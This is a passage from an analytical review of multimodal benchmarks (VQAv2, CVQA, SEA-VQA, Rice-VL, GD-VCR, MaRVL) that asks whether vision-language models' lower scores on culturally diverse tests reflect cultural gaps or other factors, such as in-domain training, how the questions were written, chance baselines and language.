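Every model in the table above was trained on VQAv2's own training questions, a practice researchers call in-domain training. Yan and colleagues went further with AliceMind-MMU, using VQAv2 questions and COCO captions in pretraining too, and training its clock module partly on clocks in COCO photographs outside the test set.

LLaVA-1.5, which Romero and colleagues tested on CVQA, would have the same kind of advantage on VQAv2 if its training data included VQAv2 questions.

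Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues measured how large such an effect can be. They fine-tuned models on one of four datasets and tested them on all four. VQAv2, GQA and Visual Genome draw on much the same stock of photographs. VizWiz is less similar, because blind people took its pictures and spoke its questions, and 28% of the questions are unanswerable, often because the picture is blurred or misses the object. None of the four was built to differ in culture. These are the results for ALBEF, a model that had seen 14 million pictures in pretraining and wrote its own answers:

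| Fine-tuned on | Tested on VQAv2 | Tested on GQA | Tested on Visual Genome | Tested on VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 72.1% | 50.1% | 39.2% | 19.8% |
| GQA | 50.3% | 64.2% | 22.8% | 12.5% |
| Visual Genome | 33.4% | 23.6% | 44.6% | 12.3% |
| VizWiz | 34.4% | 22.8% | 9.1% | 47.1% |

Within each column, the test is the same and only the training data changes. On VQAv2, the model scored 72.1% after training on VQAv2 but 50.3% after training on GQA, although GQA had about twice as many training questions. Training on Visual Genome instead of VQAv2 lowered the score by almost 39 points.

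Part of the loss occurs because the training set, Visual Genome, has no yes-or-no questions, while they make up about 38% of the VQAv2 validation questions used for this test. When the researchers counted only VQAv2 questions whose answers were common in both datasets, the loss shrank from 39 points to less than 10. For GQA, the same restriction reduced the loss from 22 points to 15.

Models also depended on the form of a question. In VQAv2's training set, questions whose answer is "chair" mostly ask what someone is sitting on, while those in GQA mostly ask what kind of furniture something is. ViLBERT, fine-tuned on VQAv2, answered 48% of the "chair" questions correctly in VQAv2 and 38% in GQA. It had also learned that "2" is a common answer to counting questions, and often gave that answer for Visual Genome pictures that showed one object.

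Exact matching exaggerated the losses, but when people graded ViLBERT's answers, the models still did worse on datasets they weren't trained on. ALBEF's score also fell from 72.1% on the usual split of VQAv2 to 49.6% on VQA-CP, which rearranges VQAv2's questions so that the common answers to each type of question differ between training and testing.

Studies of cultural bias often instead compare one model's scores on two tests, which are found along a row of the table. After training on VQAv2, ALBEF scored 22 points lower on GQA and 33 points lower on Visual Genome than on VQAv2. These drops combine two effects: the model was not trained on those datasets, and their questions differ in difficulty. The origin of the photographs explains little or none of the drops. If the same model lost 30 points on a culturally diverse test, the loss alone would not be evidence of a cultural effect.

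This baseline will differ for newer models. ViLBERT and ALBEF were pretrained on only millions of images, and Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues expected that models trained on billions might do better on unfamiliar tests. A study of a recent model therefore needs its own baseline, such as the model's scores on several general tests it was not trained on.

Of the four datasets, VQAv2 produced the models that generalised best to the others. Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues suspect this is because it is the most diverse. Its questions and objects can be diverse even though its photographs come from a narrow range of countries.

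### Whether VQAv2 is near saturation

*Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba, leaves VQAv2 out of its results for general visual question answering, although the company's researchers had announced human parity on the benchmark four years earlier. It reports results on MMBench, RealWorldQA, MMStar and SimpleVQA instead. One report cannot show that the whole industry has dropped VQAv2, and researchers such as Yu and colleagues still cited VQAv2 scores in 2026 as a sign of what models can do.

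The newer tests differ in how much room they leave for improvement. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* gives eight results for the English version of MMBench, and seven of them lie between 86.1% and 89.5%. Its eight results for SimpleVQA range from 50.3% to 63.2%.

Since about 2022, it has been fair to call VQAv2 "near-saturated" for large fine-tuned models. For saturation, Akhtar and colleagues require the differences among top models to lie within statistical noise. PaLI and BEiT-3 were 0.11 points apart. With roughly 113,000 questions in each part of the test set, chance alone can move a score by about 0.2 points. Both models had also passed the human average. They were still well short of the theoretical limit, and PaLI-X's gains suggest some room was left, so "saturated" would be too strong.

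The claim that VQAv2 is nearly saturated is harder to justify for general-purpose models tested zero-shot. A score of 78% from such a model could mean that it misreads many pictures, or that it reads them well but phrases its answers differently from the ten annotators. Exact matching can't distinguish the two. Supporting the claim would require human grading of the models' answers, or at least a judge like LAVE.

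This history also limits the use of VQAv2 as a measure of rates of progress. Its scores had the most room to rise between 2017 and 2021, but CVQA appeared only in 2024. By then, a fine-tuned model that started at 84% on VQAv2 could gain at most about 10 more points.

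## CVQA and SEA-VQA: the same models on a general and a cultural test

LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model from 2023, scores 78.5% on VQAv2 and 48.9% on the English version of CVQA. Romero and colleagues present the two scores as evidence that culturally specific questions are hard even for the best open model they tested, but the tests also differ in ways other than culture.

### How local contributors wrote CVQA

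CVQA has 10,374 questions about 5,239 pictures, covering 30 countries and 31 languages. Each of its 39 country-language pairs has at least 200 questions. Contributors had to speak the language fluently and know the local culture. Those who supplied at least 100 validated questions could become co-authors. About 89% of contributors had lived in the country for more than 16 years, based on replies from 36 of the 76.

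The guidelines urged contributors to use their own photographs, because published ones may have been in a model's training data. For subjects that were hard to photograph, such as politicians and distant landmarks, contributors could use openly licensed pictures from Flickr, Wikimedia Commons and similar collections. They sorted the pictures into ten categories. Seven come from OK-VQA, and the other three cover landmarks, traditions, and public figures and pop culture.

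Contributors wrote each question in the local language, translated it into English, and gave one correct answer and three plausible wrong ones. Answering had to require the picture, so a contributor could ask "In which month is this celebration held?" but could not name the festival. The question also had to make sense without the options. A second contributor for the same country and language checked every entry.

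One example from the Philippines pairs a picture of a rice cake with questions about what it is called (puto bumbong) and when people usually sell it (the Christmas season). VQAv2's instructions discouraged this kind of question about festival food. But not every CVQA question depends on local knowledge. The guidelines also list, as an acceptable question, what year a photograph of an Indonesian flag-raising squad was taken, with 2010, 2015, 2020 and 2023 as the options. Most Indonesians would have to guess too, unless the picture contains a clue to the date.

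### What the models scored

The standard prompt gave the country, the question and the four options. For models that produce text, Romero and colleagues counted the most probable of the letters A to D as the model's answer. They ran every question in both English and the local language.

| Model | English | Local languages | English, chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.4% | 74.3% | 67% |
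| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 66.9% | 68.5% | 56% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.6% | 35.5% | 33% |
| InstructBLIP | 49.0% | 31.9% | 32% |
| mBLIP-BLOOMZ | 39.3% | 32.7% | 19% |

The paper gives LLaVA-1.5's English score as 49.6% here but as 48.9% in the comparison with VQAv2, and doesn't explain the difference. Leaving the country out of the prompt doesn't explain it either, because that gave 48.3%. The difference is too small to affect the argument. Correcting for guessing lowers the 48.9% to about 32%.

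The English scores are the right ones to compare with VQAv2, because changing the language has a large effect of its own. LLaVA-1.5 dropped to 35.5% in the local languages, or 14% after correction for guessing. On the Mongolian questions, it scored 40% in English and 27.6% in Mongolian, which is hardly better than guessing. GPT-4o lost only about a point, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did slightly better in the local languages than in English.

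LLaVA-1.5 scored 30% without the options in the prompt, but its answer was still chosen from the four options. Romero and colleagues calculated the probability the model assigned to each full answer and took the highest. Guessing would score 25%, so the score corrected for guessing is only about 7%. Choosing the most probable answer may favour short or common phrases, such as the name of a capital over that of a smaller city, whatever the picture shows. The 7% could therefore be too low, but the model clearly relied heavily on having the options in the prompt.

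LLaVA-1.5 did best on people and everyday life, at 58.9%, and worst on food (45.4%) and pop culture (44.5%). The critics would predict this order, since dishes and celebrities differ more from country to country than everyday activities do. The source of the pictures mattered much less, with scores of 48.8% on contributors' own photographs and 49.7% on pictures from the web. Having some of the web pictures in its training data therefore can't have helped the model much.

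### What else changes between VQAv2 and CVQA

LLaVA-1.5's training data included VQAv2 and GQA, so *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) marks the model's scores on both with a star. Its GQA score rose from 51.4% to 62.0% when its developers added GQA's training data. If VQAv2's training data had a similar effect, about 10 of the 30 points between the model's VQAv2 and CVQA scores would come from training on VQAv2 but not on CVQA.

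On general tests without a star, LLaVA-1.5 scores far below 78.5%, with 66.8% on the picture questions of ScienceQA, 58.2% on TextVQA and 50.0% on VizWiz, which uses photographs taken by blind people. Scores can therefore fall by 20 to 28 points without any deliberate change of culture.

LLaVA-1.5 scores 50.0% on VizWiz and 48.9% on CVQA, but guessing can inflate both scores. CVQA is multiple-choice, and correcting for chance lowers its score to 32%. VizWiz is open-ended, but about 28% of its questions are unanswerable, so a model that always answered "unanswerable" would score roughly 28%. Using that figure as the chance level lowers the VizWiz score to about 31%. By this rough estimate, blurred and badly framed photographs are about as hard for LLaVA-1.5 as culturally specific questions.

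VQAv2 scores need a correction as well. Answering "yes" to every question earns about 26% on VQAv2, nearly the same as guessing on CVQA. If that baseline counts as zero, LLaVA-1.5's 78.5% becomes 71%, and the corrected gap between the tests is 39 points, larger than the raw gap. But a model that sees only the question scores about 44% on VQAv2, and making the same adjustment for CVQA requires a question-only score. Such a model might score above 25% on CVQA by ruling out options that don't fit the country.

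Human scores would help too, but CVQA has none. People average about 81% on VQAv2, where they disagree about wording. CVQA's contributors agreed on one correct answer for each question, so local people may score much higher than that on CVQA, though questions like the one about the flag squad would lower their scores.

Differences in difficulty are visible inside CVQA. *Why Vision Fails as a Universal Bridge* (2026) reports LLaVA-1.5-7B's scores for the separate countries, including seven where the local language is Spanish:

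| Country | LLaVA-1.5-7B on CVQA |
|---|---|
| Spain | 67.0% |
| Chile | 60.7% |
| Colombia | 56.4% |
| Argentina | 54.3% |
| Ecuador | 53.6% |
| Mexico | 48.3% |
| Uruguay | 43.5% |

Neither language nor chance can explain a spread of more than 23 points among these countries. A score based on 200 questions has a margin of error of about 7 points. Spain's lead fits the idea that models do best on Western Europe. But Chile is 17 points ahead of Uruguay, and the training data are unlikely to cover Chilean life that much better. Some contributors probably wrote harder questions, as Romero and colleagues suggest.

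Spain also serves as a crude substitute for the English-speaking baseline that CVQA lacks. It is a rich Western country with a widely used language, yet LLaVA-1.5 scores 11.5 points lower on the questions from Spain than on VQAv2. Unfamiliarity with poorer or non-Western countries is unlikely to explain that part of the drop. The estimate is rough because Spain is only one country and its contributors may have written unusually easy questions. A proper baseline would need people in, say, Ohio or Leeds to follow the same guidelines and ask about their own food, festivals and celebrities.

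### Models that VQAv2 cannot tell apart

The critics have a stronger case when they compare different models on the same test. Google's report *Gemini* (2023) gives a zero-shot VQAv2 score of 77.2% for GPT-4V, OpenAI's predecessor to GPT-4o. LLaVA-1.5-7B scores slightly higher, at 78.5%. On CVQA, however, GPT-4o leads LLaVA-1.5-7B by 26 points. Someone choosing a model by its VQAv2 score would have no reason to prefer the one that is much better at questions about local life around the world.

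The comparison combines results from two different models, GPT-4V and GPT-4o. *Pangea* (2024), which presents a multilingual model of the same name, avoids that problem by evaluating both GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.5 on many tests, including xGQA, the translated version of GQA. The table combines its results with those on VQAv2 and TextVQA.

| Test, in English | LLaVA-1.5-7B | GPT-4V or GPT-4o | Lead of the OpenAI model |
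|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 78.5% | 77.2% (GPT-4V) | −1.3 points |
| xGQA | 62.0% | 55.8% (GPT-4o) | −6.2 points |
| TextVQA | 58.2% | 78.0% (GPT-4V) | 19.8 points |
| CVQA | 48.9% | 79.1% (GPT-4o) | 30.2 points |
| xMMMU | 36.2% | 69.1% (GPT-4o) | 32.9 points |

LLaVA-1.5 leads only on VQAv2 and xGQA, the two tests whose source data its developers used for training. Both tests also have strict answer formats, which suit a model trained on them. GPT-4V had to match the annotators' wording zero-shot, while PaLI-X, a specialist model fine-tuned on VQAv2, scored 86.1% on that test.

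The other rows make it hard to conclude that VQAv2 fails to separate the models because it leaves out cultures. TextVQA tests reading, and xMMMU consists of translated college-level questions about pictures from academic subjects. Neither is about local customs, yet xMMMU separates the two models slightly more than CVQA does. GPT-4o seems to be better at nearly every hard question, including those in CVQA.

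A developer who relied on VQAv2 would also miss a difference in counting ability that has nothing to do with where the pictures come from. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) reports VQAv2 scores between 73.6% and 82.8% for eight models. The lowest, a Llama model with 90 billion parameters, is 3 points behind the small LLaVA-1.5. On the counting test CountBench, however, the Llama model scores 78.0% and LLaVA-1.5 scores 45.6%.

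VQAv2 hides large differences between models in how well they answer cultural questions. Adding photographs from Lagos and Hanoi would not reveal these differences if the questions stayed easy and some models still trained on them, but harder questions might, whatever their subject.

### Whether scores rose more slowly on CVQA

The published scores allow a few comparisons between older and newer models, and they point in different directions. InstructBLIP came out some months before LLaVA-1.5. Romero and colleagues set the two side by side, taking the general scores from Liu and colleagues:

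| Test | InstructBLIP | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VizWiz | 34.5% | 50.0% | 15.5 points |
| TextVQA | 50.1% | 58.2% | 8.1 points |
| ScienceQA (pictures) | 60.5% | 66.8% | 6.3 points |
| CVQA, English | 47.8% | 48.9% | 1.1 points |

As the critics predict, the newer model is clearly better on three general tests and barely better on the cultural one, CVQA. None of those three general tests is starred for either model. Correcting for guessing raises the CVQA gain only to about 1.5 points.

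The InstructBLIP rows may combine scores from two versions of the model. The general scores come from a version built on a language model with 7 billion parameters, while Romero and colleagues report testing a version with 4.1 billion parameters in total. The two versions use different language models and may differ in cultural knowledge. Running one version on all four tests would remove this uncertainty with little effort.

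Three generations of LLaVA, all of which *Pangea* tested, give the opposite result:

| Model | xGQA, English | xMMMU, English | CVQA, English | CVQA, local languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 62.0% | 36.2% | 48.9% | 36.5% |
| LLaVA-Next-7B | 64.8% | 36.7% | 55.7% | 42.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 64.4% | 46.3% | 65.2% | 53.7% |

From the first model to the last, the English score rose by 2.4 points on xGQA, a general test whose photographs come from the same source as VQAv2's, and by 16.3 points on CVQA. Correcting CVQA for guessing raises its gain to nearly 22 points. xGQA therefore understated the models' progress on cultural questions.

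LLaVA-1.5 had already trained on GQA, so it had made the easy gains on xGQA before the series began. It still had some room to improve, since the best specialist system that Liu and colleagues list scored 72.1% on GQA. The gain of 10 points on xMMMU suggests that the newer models know more in general and handle multiple-choice questions better, which would help on CVQA too. The results therefore don't show that models learn about other cultures faster than they learn to see. A fairer comparison would use a general multiple-choice test about everyday scenes that none of the models had trained on.

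### CVQA scores since 2024

Later CVQA scores are hard to compare. *Pangea* reports 79.1% for GPT-4o in English, nearly 4 points more than Romero and colleagues do. For the mT0 version of mBLIP, a multilingual model, *Pangea* reports 40.5%, while Romero and colleagues report 31.3%. Differences in prompts, answer extraction or the selection of questions could explain these gaps. The 9-point gap for mBLIP is as large as many of the differences between models.

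*Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge* (Nyandwi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared open models on 31 of CVQA's 39 country-language pairs. Llama 3.2-11B scored 69.6%, the original Pangea 56.9% and Aya Vision 8B, a newer multilingual model, 50.8%. CulturalPangea, which the paper introduces, scored 59.1% after training on questions about people, places and objects from 42 countries.

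Llama's lead of more than 10 points over CulturalPangea may be partly due to the table mixing English and local-language results. Llama's 69.6% is close to its English score in *Pangea* (70.2%) and well above its local-language score there (61.4%). The Pangea model's 56.9% is instead close to its earlier local-language score (57.2%) and well below its English one (64.4%). If the table does mix the two, CulturalPangea's 2.2-point gain over Pangea, the model it was built from, is more trustworthy than its gap with Llama.

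Some work from 2026 still builds on LLaVA-1.5, including *Why Vision Fails as a Universal Bridge*, which uses the 7B and 13B versions to test a new training method on CVQA. A search of research papers found no CVQA scores for the leading companies' newest models, although scores may exist elsewhere. GPT-4o's 75% to 79% dates from 2024, and current models probably do better. Without their scores, CVQA can't show whether frontier models still have a substantial cultural gap or have almost reached the test's maximum score.

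### SEA-VQA and the fall from 82% to 37%

*SEA-VQA* (Urailertprasert, Limkonchotiwat and colleagues, 2024) reports a steeper drop than CVQA does, and for a much stronger model than LLaVA-1.5. GPT-4 Turbo scored 82.2% on A-OKVQA, which tests common sense and world knowledge with COCO photographs, but 36.5% on SEA-VQA's questions about South-East Asian heritage. Both tests are multiple-choice, so their formats differ less than those of VQAv2 and CVQA.

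SEA-VQA has 1,999 questions about 515 pictures of 53 traditions in eight countries, taken from UNESCO's heritage collection. GPT-4 wrote the questions, at a total cost of less than $15. For each picture, it received the name of the tradition, the country and a description, with instructions to write 20 "challenging multiple-choice questions" that need several steps of reasoning. Each question needed one correct answer and "three nearly correct alternatives", and could not name the culture. Graduate students from South-East Asia then removed questions that were nonsensical, unanswerable or wrong, and could search the web when they were unsure.

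These instructions make the questions harder as well as culturally different. One question asks why people in Thailand bring sand to temples during a festival. The options include making artworks as offerings, using the sand in religious rituals and preparing for religious festivities, which overlap so much that someone who knows the custom might hesitate. Another question, which many Vietnamese people would probably get wrong, asks for the typical diameter range of the gongs in a Vietnamese picture. GPT-4 Turbo chose 15 to 35 centimetres, but the answer key has 25 to 80.

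Other errors do look cultural. Both tested models failed to connect the canang, an instrument, with Mak Yong theatre, and answered with Wayang Kulit, a form of shadow puppetry. They also had trouble with similar dance traditions, such as Thai Khon and the Royal Ballet of Cambodia, which local people can tell apart by costume and movement. Giving GPT-4 the same task for COCO photographs, and again requiring nearly correct alternatives, would show how much of the drop comes from the instructions.

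The reported average is also doubtful. It is labelled a micro average, which should weight every question equally, but it is inconsistent with the scores for the eight countries.

| Country | Questions | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini Pro Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambodia | 304 | 46.7% | 25.7% |
| Indonesia | 752 | 33.6% | 45.3% |
| Laos | 72 | 37.5% | 27.8% |
| Malaysia | 189 | 49.2% | 36.0% |
| Philippines | 153 | 52.3% | 30.7% |
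| Singapore | 32 | 68.8% | 21.9% |
| Thailand | 184 | 47.8% | 34.8% |
| Vietnam | 313 | 49.5% | 17.6% |

The paper reports averages weighted by number of questions of 36.5% for GPT-4 Turbo and 27.5% for Gemini Pro Vision, but its country rows give 43.0% and 34.0%. Its averages that weight countries equally, 48.2% and 30.0%, do match the rows. Using 43.0%, GPT-4 Turbo's drop from A-OKVQA is 39 points instead of 46. Corrected for guessing, its score still falls very far, from 76% to 24%.

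Gemini often answered with several letters although the prompt asked for one, so part of its drop comes from failing to follow instructions. This probably explains why it scored 17.6% on the Vietnamese questions, well below the 25% expected from guessing.

GPT-4 Turbo's 43% on SEA-VQA is also far below GPT-4o's 75% on CVQA, even though both tests ask about cultures and offer four options. GPT-4o is a newer model and CVQA covers more countries, but the gap is probably mainly due to how the questions were written. CVQA's contributors asked about things that people in their region generally know, while GPT-4 was instructed to write difficult questions for SEA-VQA. The way questions are written can therefore change a model's score on a culturally diverse test by tens of points, even if its knowledge of a culture stays the same.

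### Later models on South-East Asian questions

*Rice-VL* (Pranav, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from 2024 and early 2025 on a larger set of over 28,000 questions about 7,000 pictures from eleven South-East Asian countries. Annotators wrote most of the questions, and GPT-4 wrote the rest. The questions cover 14 subjects, including food, marriage customs and traditional games, and are true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank or open-ended.

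Pranav and colleagues adapted LAVE, which uses a language model as a judge, to rate whether an answer fits the question, contains cultural knowledge, and names the right country. Each criterion counts for up to a third of the score, so the scores are not percentages of correct answers. A correct, well-informed answer that doesn't mention the country gets only 0.67. The text of the paper halves the mark for the country, which implies a maximum of 0.83, but the instructions to the judge allow 1.0. One table includes a score of 0.87, so the 1.0 maximum must apply at least there.

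Claude 3 Opus averaged 0.65 over the eleven countries, followed by GPT-4o at 0.61, Llama 3.2-11B at 0.55, Ovis 2 at 0.53, Qwen2.5-VL at 0.48 and Ola at 0.43. Qwen2.5-VL was also the judge, but its fifth place doesn't suggest that it favoured its own answers.

These averages come from prompts that began by calling the situation "a global setting". When the prompt mentioned a South-East Asian setting instead, Ola's average rose from 0.43 to 0.70, level with GPT-4o's and ahead of Claude's 0.67. GPT-4o's score for Timor-Leste rose from 0.26 to 0.71, although its score for Thailand fell from 0.72 to 0.49. One sentence about the region can't have taught the models local customs, so it more likely encouraged them to name a country and use what they already knew. On CVQA, naming the country raised LLaVA-1.5's score by only 1.3 points, perhaps because the options already indicated what kind of answer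 to give.

*Rice-VL* has no general test for comparison, so it can't show whether these models do worse on South-East Asia than on familiar scenes, or whether newer models are narrowing any gap. It can be used to check SEA-VQA's ranking of countries, though. Indonesia was GPT-4 Turbo's worst country on SEA-VQA, but it is GPT-4o's second best in *Rice-VL* when the prompt doesn't mention the region. The models differ, but the change in question writers and scoring rules seems more likely to explain this than a sudden improvement in what OpenAI's models know about Indonesia.

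## GD-VCR and MaRVL: the same task with pictures from other regions

A model's score can change by tens of points depending on who writes the questions, so a fair comparison between regions needs the same kind of questions everywhere. Two studies from 2021 came close to this. Each kept the task and format of an existing English test built on mostly Western pictures, and collected new pictures from other parts of the world. The models they tested are long out of date, but other researchers have since run newer ones on both tests.

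### Film stills from four regions

Visual Commonsense Reasoning (VCR), a 2019 test, consists of multiple-choice questions about stills from mostly Western films. *Broaden the Vision* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduced a geographically diverse version, GD-VCR, with 886 questions about 328 stills from films, television series and documentaries.

Contributors chose scenes with strong local features, preferably events that happen everywhere but look different in each region, such as weddings and funerals. People who knew the region then wrote the questions in English, following 17 templates based on VCR's. They had to use common expressions instead of local names. For a still of a Chinese bride in red, the correct answer is "They are in a wedding", which doesn't require knowing what the ceremony is called. The questions are therefore less demanding than CVQA's questions about dishes and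 festivals, but more similar across regions.

Yin and colleagues trained two 2019 models, VisualBERT and ViLBERT, on VCR's training questions and tested them on GD-VCR. The Western stills, which came from the same source as VCR's, served as a control. Raters in the UK and the US answered 40 questions from each region.

| Region | Questions | VisualBERT | ViLBERT | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | 275 | 64.4% | 67.3% | 91.2% |
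| South Asia | 221 | 54.9% | 63.6% | 93.0% |
| Africa | 108 | 47.5% | 59.7% | 87.9% |
| East Asia | 282 | 45.5% | 50.2% | 83.1% |

Both models did best on the Western stills and worst on the East Asian ones, where they scored 17 to 19 points lower. The margin of error on that difference is about 8 points, so chance can't explain it. ViLBERT's drops of 3.7 points on South Asian stills and 7.5 on African ones are small enough to be chance.

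The wording of the questions doesn't seem to favour the West. BERT, a language model given the text without the picture, scored between 33% and 37% in every region.

The raters' scores are harder to interpret. The raters also did worst on East Asian stills, scoring 8 points lower than on Western ones. But they were outsiders to the region, so the drop could come from harder questions or from unfamiliar customs. With only 40 questions, it could also be chance. Having raters in China or Korea answer the same questions would have helped distinguish these explanations.

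### Recognition and context

A model can answer a question about a wedding picture incorrectly because it misidentifies what the picture shows, or because it lacks information about what brides wear in that country. To separate these causes, Yin and colleagues took 30 stills per region and wrote extra questions that require only recognition, such as what a person is wearing. They compared VisualBERT's accuracy on these with its accuracy on the same stills' original questions, which require some inference from context.

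| Region | Recognition | Context | Gap to the West, recognition | Gap to the West, context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | 65.2% | 66.6% | | |
| South Asia | 54.4% | 52.4% | 10.8 points | 14.2 points |
| East Asia | 58.7% | 50.5% | 6.4 points | 16.1 points |
| Africa | 56.1% | 40.4% | 9.1 points | 26.3 points |

The GD-VCR paper concludes that VisualBERT handles basic visual information similarly wherever the picture comes from, and that the gap between regions widens when a question needs regional knowledge. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. VisualBERT still scored 6 to 11 points lower outside the West on the recognition questions, and each region had only 16 to 26 of them, so the margin of error on each score is about 20 points. The results are compatible with equal recognition everywhere, but also with a recognition gap as large as the gap on questions that need regional knowledge.

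Sorting the stills by subject gives some further support. VisualBERT did about 12 points worse on non-Western weddings and religious scenes than on Western ones, and 24 points worse on stills with a groom. The gap was about 1 point for restaurants and students, and almost zero for parties. For stills with customers it was 22 points, which Yin and colleagues attribute to Asian films showing street merchants and Western films showing supermarkets. But they proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and one could just as easily have predicted a gap for restaurants. Some subjects also appear only about ten times in a region.

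### What film stills can show

GD-VCR's main weakness is that both models had trained on stills from the same source as the Western control. A Korean period drama differs from a Hollywood film in lighting, sets and camera work as well as in customs. The gap therefore combines any cultural effect with the ordinary drop in accuracy on pictures unlike the training data. That drop can be large. ALBEF, for example, scored 22 points lower on GQA than on VQAv2. A second Western control from an unfamiliar source, such as Norwegian television, would have given some idea of the drop's size here.

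Contributors also picked scenes for their local character, so the scores measure performance on weddings and festivals in film and are weak evidence of how a model handles an ordinary photograph taken in Seoul. The African part has only 40 stills, mainly from East Africa, and the test leaves out South-East Asia, the Arab world and Latin America. Awal, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Vision Language Models for Cultural Understanding*, object that film scenes miss much of everyday life and that the difficulty of the answer options can affect a multiple-choice score.

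### Whether the gap on GD-VCR closed

Yin, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *GIVL*, tested both VinVL, a stronger model from 2021, and their own model, GIVL. They pretrained GIVL largely on pictures from Wikipedia and the text of the articles, which often covers customs and history. The figures for VisualBERT and ViLBERT outside the West are averages of the regional scores above, weighted by the number of questions.

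| Model | West | Elsewhere | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualBERT | 64.4% | 49.3% | 15.1 points |
| ViLBERT | 67.3% | 56.7% | 10.6 points |
| VinVL | 77.8% | 66.8% | 11.0 points |
| GIVL | 75.4% | 70.4% | 5.0 points |

From ViLBERT to VinVL, accuracy rose by 10.6 points on Western stills and 10.1 points on stills from other regions. Accuracy was clearly higher on the Western stills, but there was no visible difference in how fast it improved. Each gap has a margin of error of 6 or 7 points, so there could still be a modest difference in the rate of improvement. GIVL halved VinVL's gap, partly by scoring higher on stills from other regions and partly by scoring slightly lower on Western ones.

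Averaging the non-Western regions together hides large differences between them. *GD-COMET* (2023) presents a model that supplies regional common sense to a separate question-answering model. The combination scored 69.9% on Western stills, 68.2% on South Asian, 64.8% on African and 53.1% on East Asian ones. Accuracy on South Asian stills had nearly reached the Western level, but accuracy on East Asian stills was still 17 points lower, as it was for ViLBERT. The same question-answering model with a general source of common sense had scored 55.6% on the African stills in two runs. Regional knowledge may therefore have helped most on the African stills, although 108 questions are few for such a comparison.

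### MaRVL and the pictures that native speakers chose

MaRVL is built on NLVR2, an English test in which a model sees two photographs and judges whether a statement about them is true, such as that one image includes a silver stylus and a device with a blue keyboard base. NLVR2's photographs came from searches for ImageNet concepts, which are taken from an English lexical database. Of the 1,000 ImageNet concepts that most researchers use, 147 are kinds of dog.

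*Visually Grounded Reasoning across Languages and Cultures* (Liu, Bugliarello and colleagues, 2021) replaced those concepts with ones that native speakers proposed. For each of five languages (Indonesian, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili, Tamil and Turkish), five speakers named common, concrete things from their culture in 18 areas, such as musical instruments. The researchers kept the most popular suggestions, each made by at least two speakers, which left 86 to 96 concepts per language. About a fifth of them are missing from the English database, including oil wrestling, the dosa and the siheyuan, a Chinese courtyard house.

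Other native speakers looked for pictures of these concepts that were typical of their own surroundings. Writers then received eight pictures in four random pairs and wrote a statement that was true of two pairs and false of the other two. One Tamil statement is that one of the two photos shows more than two players in yellow shirts taming a bull. A model needs to recognise bull taming and count shirts, but doesn't need to know which festival the event belongs to. Awal and colleagues' main objection is that MaRVL tests counting and spatial reasoning on diverse pictures but leaves out cultural common sense.

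This narrowness is an advantage when comparing regions. Native speakers judged 96.0% of a sample of MaRVL statements correctly, and *What Is Missing in Multilingual Visual Reasoning and How to Fix It* (Song, Khanuja and Neubig, 2024) reports that people score 96.2% on NLVR2. People who know the material find both tests about equally easy, so if a model does worse on MaRVL, harder statements are probably not the reason.

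### Separating language from pictures

Liu and colleagues trained two multilingual models, mUNITER and xUNITER, on the English statements of NLVR2. The models scored about 73% on NLVR2 but only 54.0% and 56.1% on MaRVL, where guessing gives 50%. The models judged all four pairs correctly for 5.7% and 7.3% of the statements, compared with 6.3% for guessing.

These drops come from both a change of language and a change of pictures and concepts. To remove the language change, the researchers machine-translated MaRVL's statements into English. Accuracy rose to 63.5% for mUNITER and 64.4% for xUNITER. Averaged over the five languages, about half of the loss therefore came from language. Five English-only models scored between 62.1% and 64.5% on the translations, so the remaining loss wasn't peculiar to the multilingual models.

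Machine translation makes mistakes of its own, so Liu and colleagues also ran a more careful check on Chinese. They had people translate MaRVL's Chinese statements into English, and 1,000 NLVR2 examples into Chinese. For xUNITER, this gives all four combinations:

| Pictures and concepts | English statements | Chinese statements |
|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | 73.0% | 57.1% |
| MaRVL, Chinese part | 64.4% | 55.0% |

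Changing the language of the statements from English to Chinese lowered accuracy by 16 points on NLVR2's pictures. Changing the pictures lowered it by about 9 points with English statements but only 2 with Chinese ones, probably because the model could barely follow the Chinese statements and was already close to the 50% expected from guessing. The English column is therefore the better measure of the loss from pictures, and the two losses can't simply be added.

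Liu and colleagues attribute the drop in English scores to concepts missing from the models' training data. That is probably right, but the models had been trained on NLVR2, and MaRVL's pictures came from a different collection and its statements from different writers. Scores might also have dropped a few points on a version of MaRVL made by people in Leeds under the same rules.

### What newer models score on both tests

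Later results show how much of the gap can come from training on NLVR2. Song and colleagues tested mBLIP before and after training it on NLVR2's English examples, and also tested general-purpose models zero-shot. All MaRVL scores are for the original languages.

| Model | Trained on NLVR2 for this test | NLVR2 | MaRVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBLIP | no | 67.3% | 66.6% |
| mBLIP | yes | 85.2% | 75.1% |
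| GPT-4V | no | 81.4% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | no | 76.4% | 72.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | no | 81.5% | 66.2% |

Before the extra training, mBLIP did almost as well on MaRVL as on NLVR2. The training added 17.9 points on NLVR2 but only 8.5 on MaRVL, opening a gap of 10 points. A developer who reported only the NLVR2 gain would have reported about twice the improvement that speakers of MaRVL's five languages got. The gap came from in-domain training on one narrow collection in English, so this result doesn't show how much of it was due to the pictures and how much to the language.

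GPT-4V did equally well on both tests, though still about 14 points below people. So by 2024, at least one leading model showed no measurable drop in performance with the new languages and pictures combined. Song and colleagues caution that they don't know whether GPT-4V was trained on examples from either test.

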